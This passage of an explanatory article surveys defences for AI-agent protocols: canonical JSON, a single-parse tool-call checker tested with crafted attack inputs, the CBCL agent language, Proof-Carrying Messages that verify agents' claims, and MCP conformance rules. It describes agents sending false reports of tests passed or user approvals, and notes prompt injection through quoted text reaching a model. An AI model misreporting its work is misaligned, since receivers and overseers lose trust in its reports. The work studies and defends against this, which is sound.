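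Unicode can still cause confusion because the letter é can be stored as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. RFC 8785 forbids programs from converting one form into the other, so two names that look identical to Ana can be different data. Programs that follow the rule will at least agree that the names are different. The RFC is not on the standards track, so a protocol's developers have to adopt it explicitly if they want everyone to use it.

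#### The November 2026 evaluation

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested the single-parse design with 7,412 crafted inputs that combined changes to names, values and numbers, and none got through. The executors in the test included server code from two official MCP kits. The design allowed all 1,120 ordinary calls they had collected from commercial models, and filled in a default that 200 of those calls had omitted.

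Checks that left the executor to reread the original bytes failed. Even with no defence, only 361 of the 7,412 inputs led to an unapproved action in the pairing for which the study gives a count, so the design's zero is more fairly compared with 361 than with 7,412. The researchers made the test harder by assuming an attacker who knew how the design worked. But they also invented the design and wrote the inputs, and nobody else has yet reported trying to defeat it.

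The prototype does not check whether a value has the right type, and it does not follow the schema keywords `oneOf` and `anyOf`, which let a tool accept alternative sets of arguments. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) announcement, the protocol's July revision newly permits both keywords in tool schemas, so a production version would have to handle them. The design parses JSON embedded as text in an argument only when the approved schema marks it, and the researchers saw no schema that did.

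The seal protects a call only from people who lack the key, because anyone who has it can approve any call. A sealed call can also run twice if an exact copy arrives within the permitted time and the executor hasn't recorded that it already accepted the call.

This design is harder to adopt when a company buys its gateway from one supplier and its tool server from another, because both products must support the same seal and the same canonical form. Changes to tools also take more work. If the booking server starts to require a new field, the checker removes that field and the server rejects every call until somebody approves the new schema. The rejections are inconvenient, but they keep the change from passing unnoticed. Until suppliers support the full design, a company can log what the executor received beside what the checker approved, though this reveals a mismatch only after the action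 has happened.

### Restricting the language

Both designs so far accept JSON as it is and control how programs read it. O'Connor instead proposes the Common Business Communication Language (CBCL), an agent language that leaves less room for disagreement. The name comes from a 1982 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy.

A CBCL message is a list in parentheses that begins with the kind of message it is. There are eight basic kinds, which O'Connor calls performatives, as in the older agent languages. Ana's assistant might write:

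`(ask @sunway "Is there a morning flight on Thursday?" :thread trip-81)`

The grammar defines a deterministic context-free language. A parser can read a message from left to right, using a stack to track open parentheses, and has only one possible next step at each point. Every valid message therefore has exactly one structure. A simpler class of grammar couldn't describe nested messages, and a more general one could allow a message to have two structures.

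Eight kinds of message are too few for most businesses, so agents can define new ones in a dialect. A logistics dialect might add `track-shipment`, with a template that turns it into an ordinary `tell` message containing the package number and route. The definition is itself a CBCL message. One agent can send it to another, which checks it and installs it without any other software. Three rules limit what a dialect can do:

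- A template may not refer to itself, directly or through other templates, so expansion always ends.
- Each dialect declares limits on its use of resources. Messages may nest at most 64 levels deep, and an expansion may produce at most 8,192 characters.
- A dialect may not redefine any of the eight basic performatives.

Messages in a dialect must also name it at the start. A parser therefore knows which rules apply before it reads the rest.

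O'Connor proved the language's main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The 176 theorems show, among other things, that the parser always stops, that it accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows, and that installing a valid dialect leaves the whole language in the same class. The last result is the most useful for a language that agents extend themselves, because it means a new dialect can't bring back structural ambiguity.

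The proofs cover a model of the language and a parser generated from it. The faster version, about 11,000 lines of Rust, relies on testing, which includes comparing its output with the proven parser's. O'Connor acknowledges that separate implementations could still differ over details such as Unicode. Programs can also act differently on a message even when they parse it into the same structure. The grammar treats a label such as `:thread` as an ordinary word, so the program that interprets the message has to supply any rule about repeated labels. The problem with Ana's repeated room number arose at the same stage.

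In exchange, dialects lose flexibility. A template can't add up the lines of an invoice, because the number of lines varies. It also can't check that one field is a correct checksum of the others, or that a reply belongs to the conversation it names. Developers have to write such rules in ordinary code, which the proofs don't cover. The Rust version is fast enough, processing a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds. The larger drawback is that existing MCP and A2A software would need a translator, which adds another place where two readings of a message can differ.

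CBCL secures the form of a message but not its meaning. A dialect can include examples of what a message should expand to, which a receiving agent can run to catch mechanical mistakes, but two agents can pass every example and still understand "morning flight" differently. O'Connor argues that the language also removes a cause of prompt injection, because its parser never confuses an instruction with data. This is true of the parser, but the text in quotation marks still goes to a language model, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the model may infer who is speaking from how the text sounds.

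### Attaching evidence to a claim

Components can agree on what a message means even when the message is false. Suppose Sunway's agent tells the airline that Ana has approved any fare up to €400. A signature can show that the agent sent this message, but not that Ana gave the approval. Somebody may have misled the agent, or it may have mistaken a failed step for a success. Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol published by Ghosh (2026), attaches evidence to such statements.

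The evidence comes from an attesting signer, a separate service that the agent can't control. The signer records the agent's tool calls and people's approvals in a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log entries that support each claim, and the signer signs the whole message. Each entry comes with a series of hashes that proves it belongs to the log. A log of *n* entries needs ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes per proof, so 20 are enough for a million entries. The airline can check all of this offline, with a public key it already trusts.

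Each claim is then marked proven if entries written by someone other than the agent establish it, failed if it is malformed or the entries contradict it, and unproven otherwise. An agent's own report that a tool succeeded never counts as proof. The first version covers four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a program reached a certain host, that it wrote a file, and that a person approved something.

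The protocol passes permissions as a chain of grants. A person must approve the exact terms of the first grant, and each later grant can only narrow the one before it. The receiver checks the whole chain, which the airline could not do with an OAuth delegation token. But the signer that signs the message must also have signed every grant in the chain. If Ana's employer and Sunway run separate signers, a chain can't pass from one to the other, so the protocol doesn't yet solve delegation between organisations.

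#### Strict readings

Ghosh found that two verifiers could disagree about the evidence itself, because programs read addresses, numbers and file paths in different ways. PCM uses what Ghosh calls a strict reading, in which the verifier doesn't choose an interpretation if the programs that might interpret a field would read it differently. If the sender can't simply rewrite the data, such as an address that a program contacted, the claim becomes unproven, the sender learns how to write it clearly, and the rest of the message is unaffected. If the sender chose the data freely, the claim fails.

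In the first full test, two verifiers that share no code disagreed on five of 879 messages. All five involved a number too large for floating-point arithmetic. After Ghosh added a rule for such numbers, the verifiers agreed on all 926 messages in the final set.

The same test also measured how strictness affects honest senders, which is rarely measured. It included 35 true messages with unusual spellings, such as a whole number written with a decimal point. The verifiers accepted five, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 18.

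#### The test on 712 false claims

Ghosh built the test set from messages in real runs in which software executed tests, wrote files, fetched web pages and asked people for approval. Ghosh labelled each message by what had happened in the run. Of the 926 messages, 712 were false, in 16 classes that ranged from invented events to expired permissions. Ghosh compared PCM with plain A2A, which does not check claims, and with models of six deployed protocols.

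| Receiver | What it checks | False messages accepted (of 712) |
|---|---|---|
| PCM | Log entries, signatures and grants | 10 |
| AP2 | A signed record of the purchase a user authorised | 504 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | The same, with a certified key for the user | 509 |
| SCITT receipts | Whether the cited entries are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed HTTP requests | The sender's signature, the time and whether the request is a repeat | 682 |
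| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | The signature on the card | 712 |
| Plain A2A | Nothing | 712 |

PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted ten. All ten relied on stale evidence. In some, a set of tests had passed but then failed after someone changed the code. In the others, a file had changed after the write that the sender cited. The log entries were real, but PCM can show only that an event happened, not that its result still holds. A receiver can refuse old evidence, and Ghosh has designed a later version in which the sender must include every log entry since the event.

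The other rows mainly show that most agent protocols weren't designed to verify such claims. AP2, for example, handles payments and has no information about tests, hosts or files, which were the subject of 450 of the false messages. It let all 450 through but caught most of the false permissions. Ghosh built the six models from the protocols' specifications, without running their software, and added them after seeing PCM's results.

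PCM's own error rate of 1.4% also calls for caution, because Ghosh revised the protocol in response to the test results. An earlier version accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Ghosh fixed several of the faults this revealed, added 47 messages to test the fixes, and ran the test again. The error rate therefore doesn't predict how PCM would handle kinds of lies that Ghosh hadn't thought of. Ghosh reports that PCM missed two of the four targets set in advance: accepting no false messages and proving at least 99% of honest claims. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims (97.4%). In the two cases it failed to prove, a program had reached a host that answered with an error.

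A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without proof, and takes about a millisecond to verify. Having to trust the signer is the more serious drawback. Whoever holds its key can invent approvals, log entries and messages, so the airline would have to trust Sunway to run its signer honestly. Ana also can't revoke a grant, which stays valid until it expires, up to 24 hours after she approved it.

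### What a specification would have to require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has already removed some ambiguities by changing its specification. Hungerford (2025), in *Establish JSON Schema 2020-12 as Default Dialect for MCP*, proposed a single default version for tool schemas because the lack of one had caused compatibility problems. The July rules for copying arguments into headers are stricter. Two copied arguments in one tool cannot have header names that differ only in capitalization, and arguments that may hold decimal numbers cannot be copied. The client must encode any text that already looks encoded, so the receiver never has to guess whether the client encoded it. A client must drop any tool whose definition breaks these rules but may keep the server's other tools.

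These rules cover the copies in the headers. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz want MCP to go further by requiring every set of arguments to have a single valid reading, rejecting repeated names, and requiring schemas to mark any argument that contains JSON text. The specification would also have to define which program fills in defaults, because missing values caused nearly all the differences in their survey of real schemas. A gateway would have to forward the call it validated rather than the text it received.

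A requirement changes little if developers overlook it, and Yang and colleagues found that the official SDKs omitted mandatory clauses about as often as optional ones. Shared conformance tests are meant to catch these omissions. Carleton (2026), in *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, wrote that subtle differences in behaviour between implementations undermine the protocol's promise of "compatibility without coordination".

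An official MCP SDK's status now depends on these tests. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a top-tier SDK must pass all applicable tests and a second-tier SDK must pass 80%, while the third tier has no minimum. The working group may demote a top-tier SDK if any test fails for four weeks straight. Formally disputed tests don't count until the dispute is resolved, so a contested rule on strictness might have no effect for a while. MCP also now requires the suite to contain a matching test before a proposed standard can become final.

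A rule against repeated names would therefore come with at least one test. Whether it worked would depend on how many tests sent bad input, since the suite that missed all 32 gaps in the Python and TypeScript kits mostly sent valid messages. PCM's suite mostly sends bad input. Of its 187 test messages, a correct verifier must accept 30, mark 46 as unproven, reject 110 and refuse to parse one. Ghosh compares only the results that a receiver acts on, so developers can word their error messages as they like.

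The tiers apply only to official kits, and many checkers and gateways use other parsers. In September, Carleton announced hosted tests that developers can run against their deployed clients and servers. A gateway that rewrites messages would also need a test that compares its input with its output.

Support for old versions of MCP will also limit any new rule for some time. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the header check is useful only if a request actually uses the July version. A server that still supports the oldest clients may treat a request with no version header as one from March 2025, when the rules didn't include the check. MCP's maintainers have promised to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, and they want to avoid further breaking changes. Meanwhile, a company can have the first program it controls reject ambiguous calls and pass on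 the rest only in canonical form.
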